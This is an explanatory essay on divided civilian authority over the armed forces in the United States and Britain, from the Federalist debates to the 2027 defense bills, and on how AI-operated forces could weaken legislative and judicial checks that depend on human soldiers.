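# Divided civilian authority over the military and the legislative check on AI-operated armed forces

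## Who controls the armed forces today, and what an AI-operated force would change

Civilian control of the military is the principle that elected leaders and the people they appoint, not generals, decide how large the armed forces should be and when they fight. Democracies broadly accept this principle but differ in how many civilians share control. In the United States, the president and Congress each hold part of it, and federal courts can rule that a military act broke the law. In Britain, the cabinet holds nearly all of it as long as a majority in Parliament supports the government.

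### How the US Constitution splits military authority

Article II of the Constitution makes the president commander in chief of the Army and Navy, and of the state militias when Congress calls them into national service. Article I gives Congress most of the other military powers, including the power to raise and fund the forces, write the rules that govern them and declare war. The political scientist Alice Hunt Friend writes in *Mightier Than the Sword* that neither set of powers is useful alone, because the president needs Congress to provide a military and Congress needs the president to fight a declared war effectively. The founders divided these powers because they feared a ruler in control of an army more than they feared the army itself.

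The Senate also votes on the president's nominees for senior military posts, and that vote seems to influence whom presidents pick. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) cites research by Jim Golby, who found that presidents of both parties are more likely to appoint officers close to their own ideology when their party controls the Senate.

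Courts neither command nor fund the armed forces, but a judge who finds a military act unlawful can issue an injunction, which is an order to stop (or sometimes to act). Disobeying it can be punished as contempt.

Congress exercises most of its power over the military through the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy, and yearly appropriations acts, which provide the money. The Senate's draft NDAA for fiscal year 2027, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), shows the range of military matters Congress regulates. It has sections on the number of troops in each force, basic pay, fighter inventories, courts-martial and notice to Congress when a general leaves a post early. Another section would forbid scrapping aircraft from the Second World War. According to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee, the bill would also bar any cut to the US military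 posture in Korea until the secretary of defense certifies to Congress that the change is in the national interest.

Congress can also refuse to pass the defense policy bill. In July 2026 Senate Democrats blocked it over the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version a week later, 216 to 212, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Blocking the bill is a blunt way to object to a war, because the same bill covers the military's pay raise and shipbuilding.

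The scholar Mackubin Owens, quoted by Blankshain, describes roughly how the branches divide control in practice. The president and the secretary of defense control the use of force, including strategy and rules of engagement. Congress directly controls the size, equipment and organization of the forces, and has an indirect say over doctrine and personnel.

Congress put the services under a single secretary in 1947 and enlarged the secretary's powers in 1949 and 1958. Friend argues that in doing so, Congress gave up much of its leading role in military budgets and regulation to the executive branch. Orders now pass down a chain of command that does not include Congress, from the president through the secretary of defense to the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct forces from several services in one region or for one function.

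Britain also divides control of the armed forces between the executive and the legislature, but in a different way. The monarch is the formal head of the armed forces, but the prime minister and cabinet decide where to send them, and no statute requires ministers to win a vote in Parliament first. Parliament does vote the money, and the law on military discipline lapses unless Parliament renews it. The important difference from the United States is that British ministers sit in Parliament and keep their jobs only while the House of Commons backs them, so a hostile majority can hardly control the defense budget for years while the government stays in office, as routinely happens in the United States. The Commons can still refuse to support the government's military plans. In August 2013 it voted against military action in Syria, and the cabinet dropped the plan.

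### Principals, agents and responsiveness

Political scientists often describe these arrangements in terms from economics. A principal gives a task to an agent, who may want different things and usually knows more about the work.

Suppose a brother and sister inherit a house and hire a builder to fix the roof. The siblings are the principals and the builder is their agent. He knows far more about roofs than they do, and would like to use slate because it pays better. If the sister owned the house alone, she would be a unified principal. She could give one instruction, inspect the work, and withhold the last payment if she had asked for tile and found slate. But the siblings are divided principals, because they own the house together and disagree. The brother wants the cheapest roof and the sister wants one that lasts. This gives the builder more freedom, since he can take his case for slate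 to the sister or keep working while the two of them argue. The great merit of joint ownership is that neither sibling can have the builder knock down the other's bedroom.

When principal–agent theory is applied to the military, civilians are the principals and the armed forces are the agent. Peter Feaver, who brought the theory into the study of civil–military relations, holds that the two sides generally agree on the aim of national security but differ over the means. As Blankshain summarizes the theory, civilians cannot rely on professional ethics alone to get what they asked for, so they have to monitor the military and punish misbehavior.

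Responsiveness is how far the military does what its civilian masters want rather than what it prefers. The idea is harder to apply when those masters disagree, because an officer who does exactly what the president wants may be defying Congress. A finding that divided civilians get a less responsive military therefore doesn't show whether the public is worse off. That depends on what the military would otherwise have done and for whom.

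### What counts as an AI-operated force

In an AI-operated force, AI systems rather than people make and carry out most decisions below the top level of command. A president, a secretary and some senior commanders might still set the aims, but software would do most of what staffs, junior officers and enlisted soldiers do now, from routing supplies and reading sensor data to choosing targets and firing.

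Whether a force is AI-operated depends on who makes its decisions, and the number of drones it has is a poor guide to that. The MQ-9 Reaper has no one aboard, but a crew on the ground flies it, so a fleet of Reapers is a human-operated force. But if software picks the targets and plans the strikes, and a tired officer approves them in batches, much of the decision-making has already passed to the software, even if every aircraft has a pilot. The definition doesn't depend on the term "autonomous weapons", whose meaning no one can agree on, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

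No state has a mostly AI-operated force. Ukraine set up a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024 and Russia followed in 2025, but each is part of an army of hundreds of thousands of soldiers. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* sets aside $202.9 billion for the pay and benefits of service members and their families, a little under a fifth of the bill's nearly $1.1 trillion.

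The US military uses unmanned systems in combat. In *Wicker Helping Military Embrace 21st Century Warfare*, Roger Wicker describes unmanned vessels that have struck enemy targets, scouted, cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz and carried out a search-and-rescue mission. Wicker chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee and is promoting a new command for such systems, so this is an advocate's list. The term "unmanned" also doesn't specify how autonomous the vessels were. An earlier Pentagon program, Replicator, aimed to field large numbers of cheap, disposable autonomous systems within two years.

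AI is also moving into staff work. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon had by then been using commercial AI models for some time. It had already cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after the company tried to restrict their use with autonomous weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

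### The Pentagon's own rule

The main American rule on how far a weapon may act alone is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them.

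The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the key phrase has never had a clear definition. The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. An operator who confirms every target has arguably exercised judgment, but so has a commander who studies an area, decides that everything moving in it is hostile and releases a swarm for six hours. Because the directive is about weapons, its review also largely excludes software that plans an operation or recommends a target to a human officer, although such software may affect the outcome more than the weapon does.

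Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. This is the most important fact about the directive for the division of authority, and it is one reason members of both armed services committees put provisions on autonomy into their 2027 bills.

### The proposed robotics command

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, or RASCOM. It would be a combatant command under a four-star officer, with authority to test equipment and limited authority to buy it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, according to congressional officials, the Ukrainian and Russian branches had influenced the idea, and the committee chose a combatant command over a separate military service after a long debate.

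The proposal would probably allow the command to be created, not require it. The committee's own summary, which DefenseScoop (2026) quotes, refers to "permitting the establishment" of the command, and officials told reporters the same. The Arms Control Association, however, describes a mandate to create it.

The robotics command's commander would have authority over "all functions relating to robotic and autonomous systems", including their use in operations through other combatant commands, according to the bill text in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026). The association, which advocates for the Air Force and Space Force, opposes the plan. It argues that drones belong with the crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles they fight beside, and that a separate command would cut them off from the officers responsible for winning the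 battle. This objection concerns military efficiency, not the command's effect on civilian control.

The executive branch has since moved ahead with a similar idea. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" (Oliverio, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). The Pentagon wants it to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Under a November 30 memo, staff must confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers by the end of December, and if no legislation comes, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

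It is unclear how much the Pentagon could do by that route. Vincent reports that a new combatant command requires authorization by statute. But section 161 of Title 10 of the US Code already directs the president to establish combatant commands, so Congress may be needed mainly to grant the service-like powers over buying and personnel. Either way, the officials who drafted the memo are planning for a command that Congress has not approved.

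### What would change

Many of the controls in the yearly defense bill work on people. Congress caps the number of troops, sets their pay and writes the code under which courts-martial punish them. The Senate confirms their commanders. When a judge forbids an operation, officials and officers have to decide to stop it. In an AI-operated force, Congress could still refuse to pay for machines and could still pass laws on how the military uses them. But a cap on troop numbers does little to limit a force with few troops, and a court-martial cannot try software. An order might pass through a handful of people instead of the hundreds it passes through now, any of whom might refuse it, report it or later testify about it.

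How serious this would be depends on two disputes. The older one is over whether dividing authority over the military among several civilian masters weakens their control of it or strengthens the public's protection against whoever commands it. The newer one is over whether the checks that Congress and the courts hold today work because of what the law provides or because orders have to pass through human soldiers and officials to be carried out.

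## The case for dividing military authority: the fear of a standing army

The case for dividing authority over the military starts from the fear, older than the United States, that whoever commands a permanent army can use it to rule. People who hold this view worry at least as much about loyal generals as about disloyal ones. A king or president whose troops obey every order can collect taxes nobody voted for, close a legislature or stay in office after losing an election, so stricter obedience to the person at the top makes the problem worse.

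Friend traces the idea to English pamphlets that circulated in the American colonies. In 1697 the English writer John Trenchard blamed standing armies, the professional forces a state keeps in peacetime, for the loss of liberty in one nation after another. A colonial pamphlet of 1768 warned of "the designs of the crown" when backed by such an army. The colonists blamed the king rather than his soldiers, so they wanted what Friend calls "civilian control of civilians", in which no single politician would control the whole army.

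### An army that expires: Britain from 1689 to 2026

England had recent experience of the problem. Charles II kept about 5,000 regular troops in peacetime on his own authority, and James II raised the number to 30,000, as Hamilton, in *Federalist 26*, reminded American readers a century later. After James fled the country, the Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep a standing army in the kingdom in peacetime without Parliament's consent. (British officials date the act to 1688, because the legal year then began in March.)

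Parliament found a way to enforce this rule almost by accident. In March 1689 a regiment at Ipswich mutinied, and its officers had no lawful power to court-martial anyone in England in peacetime. The first Mutiny Act gave them that power, but only for about seven months. If Parliament let the act lapse, officers could not lawfully punish a soldier who walked out of camp. The king could therefore have a disciplined army only as long as Parliament kept agreeing to it. Parliament renewed the act until 1879, usually for a year at a time, with one gap around 1700. It then passed a longer-lasting code, which still needed a yearly act to stay in force.

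The arrangement survives in a looser form. Since the 1950s Parliament has passed a new Armed Forces Act every five years, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). In the years between, both Houses must approve an order to keep the law in force for up to another twelve months. The current law is the Armed Forces Act 2006. Mills explains in *Armed Forces Bill 2024-26* (2026) that British service members have no contract of employment, and that the act supplies the system of command, discipline and justice that holds them to their duty to obey lawful orders.

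The last five-year renewal, the Armed Forces Act 2021, expires at the end of 2026, and in early December its replacement was still not law. The government introduced the new bill in January. In October the House of Lords defeated the government by 259 votes to 173 on a standard for military housing, according to Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill*. The Commons sent the bill back with disagreements in late November, and the Lords took it up again on December 1, according to UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026). The current yearly order expires on December 14, according to Hansard's *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025 Debate* (2025).

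Nobody seems to be using the renewal deadline to threaten the army's existence. In a July debate in the Lords, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Armed Forces Bill*, the Conservative opposition said it fully supported the bill, and the minister said that Parliament, rather than the king or the executive, has the authority to control the forces. The minister was correct as a matter of law, but Parliament designed the renewal requirement to restrain a king it could not remove, and today the cabinet leads the Commons majority that votes on renewal. The requirement would probably restrain the government only if members of its own party revolted.

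The Commons also votes each year on the maximum number of people in each service. The 2026 bill would simplify this control by dropping separate statutory reports on reserves and on air force numbers. The Ministry of Defence says it will keep a yearly vote on the size of each active force because the principle goes back to the Bill of Rights.

Like many of the American controls, both of these apply to people. A drone does not need an Armed Forces Act to make it follow orders, so an AI-operated force could in principle keep working after the act lapsed, though the few humans commanding it would no longer be under military law. To keep the old effect, a legislature would have to apply the expiry date to the machines, for example by authorizing AI systems only for a fixed period unless it renews the authorization.

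### Newburgh, 1783

Americans had their own scare with an army before the Constitution was written. In early 1783, the Revolutionary War was nearly over, and the Continental Army was camped at Newburgh, New York, after years of irregular pay. Congress had promised its officers half-pay for life but had not acted on the promise. ACOUP's *Collections*, a series of essays on military history, describes what followed. The officers petitioned for a lump sum instead. A faction in Congress that wanted a stronger central government saw that it could use their anger, and its leader, Robert Morris, encouraged them to press Congress harder.

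On March 10 two anonymous letters went around the camp, one calling an unauthorized meeting and the other threatening that the army would refuse to disband. Washington objected to the meeting and called his own for March 15, which he attended after letting people think he would stay away. He gave a short speech against the plot, then took out a letter from Congress and fumbled for a pair of spectacles that few officers had seen before, remarking that he had grown gray and almost blind in the country's service. The conspiracy collapsed, and the officers voted to affirm their confidence in Congress.

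ACOUP describes this more as an attempt by a losing faction of Congress to bring the army in on its side than as a fight between the army and Congress. That fits the view that civilians are a large part of the danger, but it is a problem for the proposed remedy of dividing authority among them. The quarrel among the civilians gave one side a reason to court the officers, and one general's conduct stopped them rather than any legal check.

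### What Brutus feared, and how Publius answered

The Constitution drafted in 1787 allowed Congress to keep an army in peacetime. The Anti-Federalists, who opposed ratification, attacked this power. The most systematic of them wrote in New York under the name Brutus. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay answered the Anti-Federalists in *The Federalist*, a series of essays they wrote under the name Publius.

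Brutus feared that rulers might use a large army to hold on to powers they had usurped, or that the army might overthrow the government and install its own leader, as Caesar's did in Rome and Cromwell's in England. He also cited Newburgh, writing that the anonymous letter had hit the officers "like an electric shock" and that American liberty would probably have ended with the war if a Caesar had been in Washington's place.

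Brutus also argued that governments get people to obey either by having their confidence or by using force. In a republic as large as the United States, he thought, people would hardly know their representatives and would not trust them, so the government would come to rely on soldiers to enforce its laws.

He proposed that the Constitution forbid peacetime troops except for guards at arsenals and garrisons on the frontier. Congress could raise an army if a foreign power threatened to attack, but any other peacetime force would need the votes of two-thirds of both houses.

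The University of Louisville's *On Standing Armies and Militias* summarizes the *Federalist* essays as replies to both the critics' reading of the Constitution and the theory behind it. Hamilton addressed the text in *Federalist 24*, arguing that a stranger who heard the complaints would assume the Constitution let the president raise armies alone, when it actually gives that power to an elected legislature. He added that most state constitutions did not forbid peacetime armies either.

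Hamilton's best theoretical argument is probably the one in *Federalist 25*, that a ban on peacetime forces would stop the country from preparing for an invasion until the invasion had begun. Governments would therefore break the ban whenever they felt threatened, and each breach would make it easier to ignore the rest of the Constitution. His examples included Pennsylvania, which had raised troops in peacetime despite its own declaration of rights. Madison made the related point in *Federalist 41* that a country cannot safely limit its own defenses unless it can also limit its enemies' forces.

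Hamilton also used the fear of standing armies to argue for union. If the states split into separate confederacies, he wrote in *Federalist 8*, frequent war and the constant fear of it would "infallibly produce" standing armies. The weaker states would build them first, their neighbors would follow, and every government would have to strengthen its executive. A single union, separated from its strongest enemies by the Atlantic, would need only a small force.

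*Federalist 27* takes up Brutus's point about size. Hamilton expected that as people got used to a national government that worked through ordinary courts and magistrates, it would need force less often. This prediction has mostly held up, in that Americans pay federal taxes without soldiers stationed in every town. But how often a government needs soldiers is little guide to what it could do if it wanted to misuse them.

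### The two-year limit and the separation of command from purse

The framers rejected Brutus's ban but kept a weaker version of the Mutiny Act. Article I lets Congress raise and support armies, but no army appropriation may last longer than two years. In *Federalist 26*, Hamilton explains that this limit forces Congress to debate at least once every two years whether to keep an army at all, and to vote on it in front of its constituents. Congress cannot give the president permanent funds for an army, even if it wants to. Since voters choose the whole House every two years, they get a say before each renewal.

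Hamilton also thought time was a protection. An army large enough to threaten the country would have to grow by stages, so the president and Congress would have to keep up a conspiracy through several elections while the opposition party looked for something to expose.

The limit works together with the separation of command from money. A president who wants to turn the army on the country needs Congress to keep paying for it, and members of Congress who want to use it to stay in power need a president willing to give the orders. Madison argues more generally in *Federalist 51* that each branch should have the means and a motive to resist the others, so that the protection does not depend on anyone's good character. Friend counts the division of Congress into two chambers as a further division of military power.

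The obvious weakness of the two-year limit is that Congress can vote the money again, and it nearly always has. The main exception came in 1877. House Democrats wanted to stop the president from using troops to support Republican governments in the South, the Senate refused, and Congress adjourned without funding the army. Soldiers went without pay from July to November, but this didn't stop operations. They stayed on duty, and that summer President Hayes sent them against striking railroad workers. The following year, Congress used its funding power to win a lasting rule. It attached the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the army's use in enforcing domestic law, to an army funding bill.

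The two-year limit has a second weakness, which may matter more for an AI-operated force. In 1904 the Justice Department advised that the limit covers money to raise and support an army in a narrow sense, not money for the equipment the army fights with. In 1948 the attorney general applied the same reading to aircraft. Congress now routinely makes money for buying weapons available for three years. The Constitution also sets no time limit on money for the Navy. If machines replace most of the soldiers, most of the force may fall outside the one clause the framers wrote to make an army's funding expire.

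### The militia and Madison's arithmetic

The third device was the militia, the body of ordinary male citizens whom the states could call up to fight. The constitutional clause that Hamilton defends in *Federalist 29* lets Congress organize and arm the militia and prescribe its training, but has the states appoint its officers and carry out the training. He argues that a good militia would reduce the need for a standing army and, if the country had to have a large army anyway, would stand against it with nearly equal skill in arms. *Federalist 28* adds that militia from the rest of a state could put down a small disturbance in one part of it without regular troops.

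In *Federalist 46*, Madison asked readers to assume the worst case, in which the federal government raises the largest army the country can support and that army is entirely devoted to it. He wrote that, by the best estimates he knew of, no country can keep a standing army larger than one hundredth of its population, or one twenty-fifth of those able to bear arms. In the United States, that meant an army of no more than 25,000 or 30,000 men. A militia of nearly half a million would oppose them.

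The figures imply a population of 2.5 to 3 million and a militia 17 to 20 times the size of the army. Madison's population figure was too low, since the census of 1790 counted about 3.9 million people, nearly 700,000 of them enslaved. An army of one hundredth of that number would have 39,000 soldiers. The militia would still outnumber it by about 13 to one, so his conclusion holds.

The one-percent ceiling reflects the limits of a farming economy, where every soldier is a worker taken off the land whom the remaining workers have to feed. Industrial economies have exceeded it, at least in wartime. In 1945 the United States had about 12 million people in uniform out of 140 million, or nearly 9 percent. Today's active force of 1.3 million is about 0.4 percent of the population, well below Madison's limit. But his calculation also relied on a militia much larger than the army, and regular troops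 now outnumber its nearest equivalent, the National Guard, by three to one. The Guard has around 430,000 members, gets most of its money from the federal government and can come under the president's command.

Madison's argument had therefore lost much of its force long before anyone proposed an AI-operated military, and such a military would remove most of what remains. The number of machines that can fight depends on factories, chips, energy and money, and hardly at all on population. If a combat drone cost $100,000, the $202.9 billion that the Senate's 2027 defense bill sets aside for service members' pay and benefits would buy about two million of them.

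Madison also relied on the militia being made up of citizens who defended their own liberties under officers chosen from among themselves. Anti-Federalists distrusted regular soldiers because long service cut them off from society. But even a regular soldier has parents and neighbors, and may hesitate to fire on them. An AI system has no such ties, and unless its developers build in some reason to refuse, it has the habit of obedience that eighteenth-century writers feared in professional troops.

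Hamilton's point about time also becomes weaker, but only partly. Two million drones would take years to build, and Congress would almost certainly notice the factories. But a software update could make an existing fleet far more capable within days, without a vote.

An AI-operated force would still depend on money. It would need power, spare parts, data centers and contractors, and Congress funds most military operations and maintenance one year at a time. In one respect, cutting off funds would be safer than it was in 1783, because drones would not become angry over back pay. Congress's control of funding is a strong check on building such a force, but it would take longer to limit the use of an existing one. An unpaid army shrinks as soldiers desert or their enlistments end, while a government that already owned a large stock of working machines could use them for some time after Congress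 stopped paying.

### The large army that did not bring tyranny

The most obvious objection to all this is that the United States has kept a very large standing army since the Second World War, and no president or general has used it to set up the kind of dictatorship Brutus feared.

The question hardly arose for most of American history because the army was tiny. After the Revolution, Congress replaced the Continental Army with a single regiment of 700 men, according to ACOUP. Madison thought the people would never consent to a long military build-up, and Constituting America's *Federalist No. 46* notes that he was right for about a century and a half. The country demobilized quickly after both the Civil War and the First World War.

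That changed after 1945. Missiles and nuclear weapons seemed to leave no time to raise an army once a war had started, so Congress kept one permanently. In Friend's account, officials then began to worry about whether civilians were strong enough to control so large a military, and stopped worrying about whether anyone controlled the civilians. President Truman assured Congress that concentrated military power was no threat as long as the head of the department was a civilian answerable to the president, Congress and the people. Some members were not convinced, including Carl Vinson, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, who fought the 1958 reorganization because he thought it gave the president too much power. By the 1980s, staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote that fears of the military threatening American democracy "are misplaced".

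Friend would say that the staff answered only half of the question. They looked at whether generals had ever threatened civilian control, and none had. The founders had also asked what a civilian might do with obedient generals. On this second question, Friend judges that the reforms left civilians' control over other civilians in place but "handicapped" it.

The peaceful record is also weak evidence that the country could do without divided authority, because authority was divided the whole time. ACOUP credits some of that record to Congress's habitual suspicion. Congress repeatedly refused to create a powerful general staff on the German model, in which one chief plans and directs the whole army, and in 1947 it again split planning, advice and command among several offices. The First World War suggests the suspicion was reasonable. By 1918 General Erich Ludendorff was running much of Germany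 as well as its war effort, and in Britain the prime minister, David Lloyd George, found it politically impossible to dismiss commanders he distrusted.

But the same record doesn't show that dividing authority kept the country free. Britain concentrated authority in the cabinet and has also avoided military dictatorship. ACOUP mainly credits a bargain in which officers stay out of domestic politics, politicians don't use the army in domestic politics, and the public trusts the army in return. On this account, laws restrain armed people only as far as those people agree to be restrained. If so, much of the protection has come from the training and habits of hundreds of thousands of officers and soldiers, most of whom an AI-operated force would no longer employ.

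## The case for one chain of command under the president

If soldiers' own training and habits do much to restrain an army, it matters whom those soldiers think they answer to. Defenders of a single chain of command want that to be the president. They can accept that a president could misuse an obedient army, but they think it more likely that officers with several masters will end up obeying none of them, and that voters won't know whom to blame.

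### Hamilton's "single hand"

Hamilton defended Congress's power to fund the army, but he also wrote the best-known argument for giving command to one person. In *The Executive Department Further Considered*, the seventieth *Federalist* essay, published in March 1788, he argued that good government needs an energetic executive and that energy depends first on unity. He wrote that one person can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch", and that each additional person makes this harder. He mentioned the harm that quarrels between consuls had done to Rome, but he found little guidance in history on this point and relied mainly on how people behave. He argued that people who share an office as equals easily become rivals or even enemies. In an emergency, he wrote, divided leaders could block vital measures and even split the country into rival factions, each backing a different leader.

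Hamilton also argued that when several people share a decision, each can blame the others. A governor can claim that his council overruled him, or that its members were too divided to agree on anything better. New York's governor and council had blamed each other after some scandalous appointments. Voters cannot punish a bad decision if they cannot tell who made it, so Hamilton thought a single executive was safer as well as faster.

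Ten days later, Hamilton applied this argument to the military in *The Federalist 74*. He thought the point so obvious that he gave it only one paragraph. He wrote that directing a war needs "the exercise of power by a single hand" more than any other task of government. Even the states that made their governors share power with a council had mostly left military command to the governor alone.

Hamilton was arguing only against having two presidents or a president who needed a council's consent, not against Congress. In *Federalist 70* he wrote that quick decisions in a legislature are "oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement there encourages deliberation and checks the majority. In *Federalist 69* he had described the commander in chief as the country's top general and admiral, and said the legislature would raise and regulate the forces.

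### Huntington's officer with two masters

The political scientist Samuel Huntington made the fullest modern case against dividing authority in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). *Democracy at Arms* (Owens, 2007) calls it Huntington's most influential book, "for better or worse". Huntington had already argued in a 1956 article, *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, that in the twentieth century the Constitution "obstructs the achievement of civilian control", although people often call civilian control one of its basic principles.

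Huntington argued that in 1787 the United States had almost no career officers. Men like Washington moved between farming, politics and war, so the framers saw no separate military profession that needed controlling. They worried about which politicians would control the soldiers, and he thought they divided that power expertly. Over the next century, though, officers became a profession with their own schools and lifelong careers. The modern problem, he wrote, is "the relation of the expert to the politician" (quoted in Desch 1999, *Civilian Control of the Military*).

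Huntington's solution was what he called objective control, in which politicians leave officers to run purely military matters, and officers in return stay out of politics and carry out the policy of whoever lawfully holds power. The law professor Robert Atkinson reduces the reasoning to one premise, that the less competent should defer to the more competent (Atkinson 2015, *The Limits of Military Officers' Duty to Obey Civilian Orders*). On that premise, politicians should defer to officers on tactics, because officers know more about using force, and officers should defer to politicians on policy, because politicians are better judges of what the country should aim for. Desch summarizes the alternative, subjective control, as civilians trying to control the military at every level and make it look more like civilian society.

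Objective control requires an officer to know whose policy to carry out, and the separation of powers can make that unclear. Suppose the president's budget pays for ten fewer ships than the head of the Navy thinks necessary, and a Senate committee asks the admiral whether the budget is adequate. Saying yes would mislead Congress, which has to vote on the money, while saying no would give the president's opponents an argument against him. Either answer has political effects, and the admiral may notice that he can get his ships by choosing whether to please the president or Congress. Politicians on both sides then have a reason to seek his support. Huntington argues that a system meant to stop any one politician from controlling the military therefore weakens the control that all of them have.

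Huntington also criticized the commander-in-chief clause because it tempts presidents to act as generals and encourages military chiefs to bypass the civilian secretary and deal directly with the president.

Desch partly agrees with Huntington. He calls an assertive Congress an important check on executive power, but says it is likely to dilute the executive's authority and so weaken civilian control. He also notes that authority has been divided since 1789, so the theory implies constant tension between civilians and the military, yet in his view civilian control was firm during the Cold War and weakened after it. He attributes the change mainly to the loss of a foreign threat that had helped keep civilians united. If he is right, divided authority weakens civilian control mainly when politicians disagree. Huntington's claim has other support, including the political scientist Deborah Avant's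 finding that the British army, under a unified cabinet, adapted to civilian leaders' wishes more readily than the American army did.

### The democratic version

The simplest argument for unity is that the whole country votes for president but not for generals. Desch argues more generally that voters can replace civilian leaders who make bad decisions but have a harder time holding officers to account. Suppose a president wins office promising to end a war, and the generals drag out the withdrawal. The voters have lost some of their say over the war, even if the generals are right about it. A force that carried out the president's policy exactly would let voters connect the results to one person and vote accordingly.

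The president's accountability to voters is a strong argument against resistance by officers, but a weak one against Congress. Voters elect Congress too, and a law that restricts a troop withdrawal has passed two elected chambers and usually has a president's signature. The argument also works less well in a president's second term. When Hamilton wrote, a president could run for reelection indefinitely, but since 1951 the Constitution has barred anyone from being elected president more than twice. Voters can therefore punish a second-term president only by voting against the president's party.

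### Why AI appeals on this view

Presidents have long found it hard to get the government to do what they say. In an interview with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein recalls Harry Truman's prediction about Eisenhower, the general who was about to succeed him (Goldsmith, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). Truman expected that Eisenhower would sit at his desk saying "do this, do that" and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein thinks AI could change this. Officials might have to clear their decisions with software trained on the president's speeches and public statements and corrected by his or her regular feedback. Rozenshtein is warning about this prospect more than recommending it.

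Truman added that the presidency would not be anything like the Army, which suggests that soldiers already obey better than civil servants do. AI would therefore have less resistance to remove in the military, but its appeal is still clear. Software does not seek promotion or defend its own branch of the armed forces. Unless something in its training led it to, it would not leak a plan to a reporter, stall an order or take its case to a friendly senator. It could also record every step, so the president could check what the force had done. Someone who accepts Huntington's diagnosis would see this as a military that cannot play its civilian superiors off against each other.

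This argument assumes that the software does what its commanders want, and that they know what they want. Goldsmith tested the idea on a case from September 2025, when US forces struck an alleged drug-smuggling boat twice. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Goldsmith doubted that an AI system trained on the president's preferences would have judged this better than the people involved. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and that AI would help least with such prominent decisions. He argued that it only has to do better than people across the much larger number of minor decisions.

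If a president has no settled view about a target, subordinates have no view to carry out, and the software or the people who trained it would make the choice. Hamilton's problem of blame would then return, because the president could say that the system recommended the strike, much as a governor once said that his council had overruled him.

The constitutional argument for one chain of command may also limit how far a president can rely on AI. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, expects presidents to use their own AI advisers. DiNapoli notes that most restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind a president. But the Constitution makes the president alone commander in chief, so the president might not be free to hand command to a machine.

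### The legal claim today

Lawyers call the strongest form of presidential control the unitary executive theory. As Rozenshtein explains it to Goldsmith, the powers Article II gives the president belong to the president personally, so the president must be able to direct the officials who exercise them and fire those who refuse. Much of the argument over the theory concerns civilian agencies whose heads Congress has tried to protect from dismissal. Few people dispute that the president is at the top of the military chain of command. They disagree about a further claim, that Congress cannot restrict by law how the president uses that command. Someone could accept the theory and reject this claim, because a president with full control of the executive branch may still have to obey statutes.

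The Trump administration pressed the further claim against the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2026. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025), issued on September 9, argued that several provisions infringed on the president's role as commander in chief, including the direction of troop movements. These were among its objections:

| What the Senate bill would have done | The administration's objection |
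|---|---|
| Required plans and analysis 90 days before any action on a regional combatant command (section 919) | "infringes on the President's role as Commander in Chief" |
| Made certain European Command funds depend on a certification and an assessment (section 1225) | Would "constrain constitutionally granted Executive decision-making authority" |
| Barred spending to reduce bases in Syria until 15 days after the secretary certified certain conditions (section 1217) | "could present serious constitutional concerns" |
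| Barred cuts to the US posture in Korea unless the secretary certified that they were in the national interest (section 1233) | "seeks to limit the President's authority as Commander in Chief" |
| Required five days' notice, with reasons, before removing a service's top lawyer early (section 502) | "inconsistent with the President's role as Commander in Chief" |
| Required the Air Force to keep at least 103 A-10 attack aircraft (section 137) | "could interfere with" the president's discretion over the military |

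Most of these provisions would have let the president act but required the administration to wait, give notice or state a reason. The objection about the A-10 seems the weakest, because deciding what equipment the forces have is close to the center of Congress's power to raise and support them. The office did not discuss Congress's Article I power to make rules for the armed forces, which is the obvious reply to several of its points.

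In December the Office of Management and Budget strongly supported the final bill in another *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025). When Trump signed it, the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025) listed sections that "purport to dictate" the country's position in military and foreign affairs, and promised to treat them consistently with the president's authority as commander in chief. That wording leaves the president room to disobey those sections, though it does not commit him to doing so.

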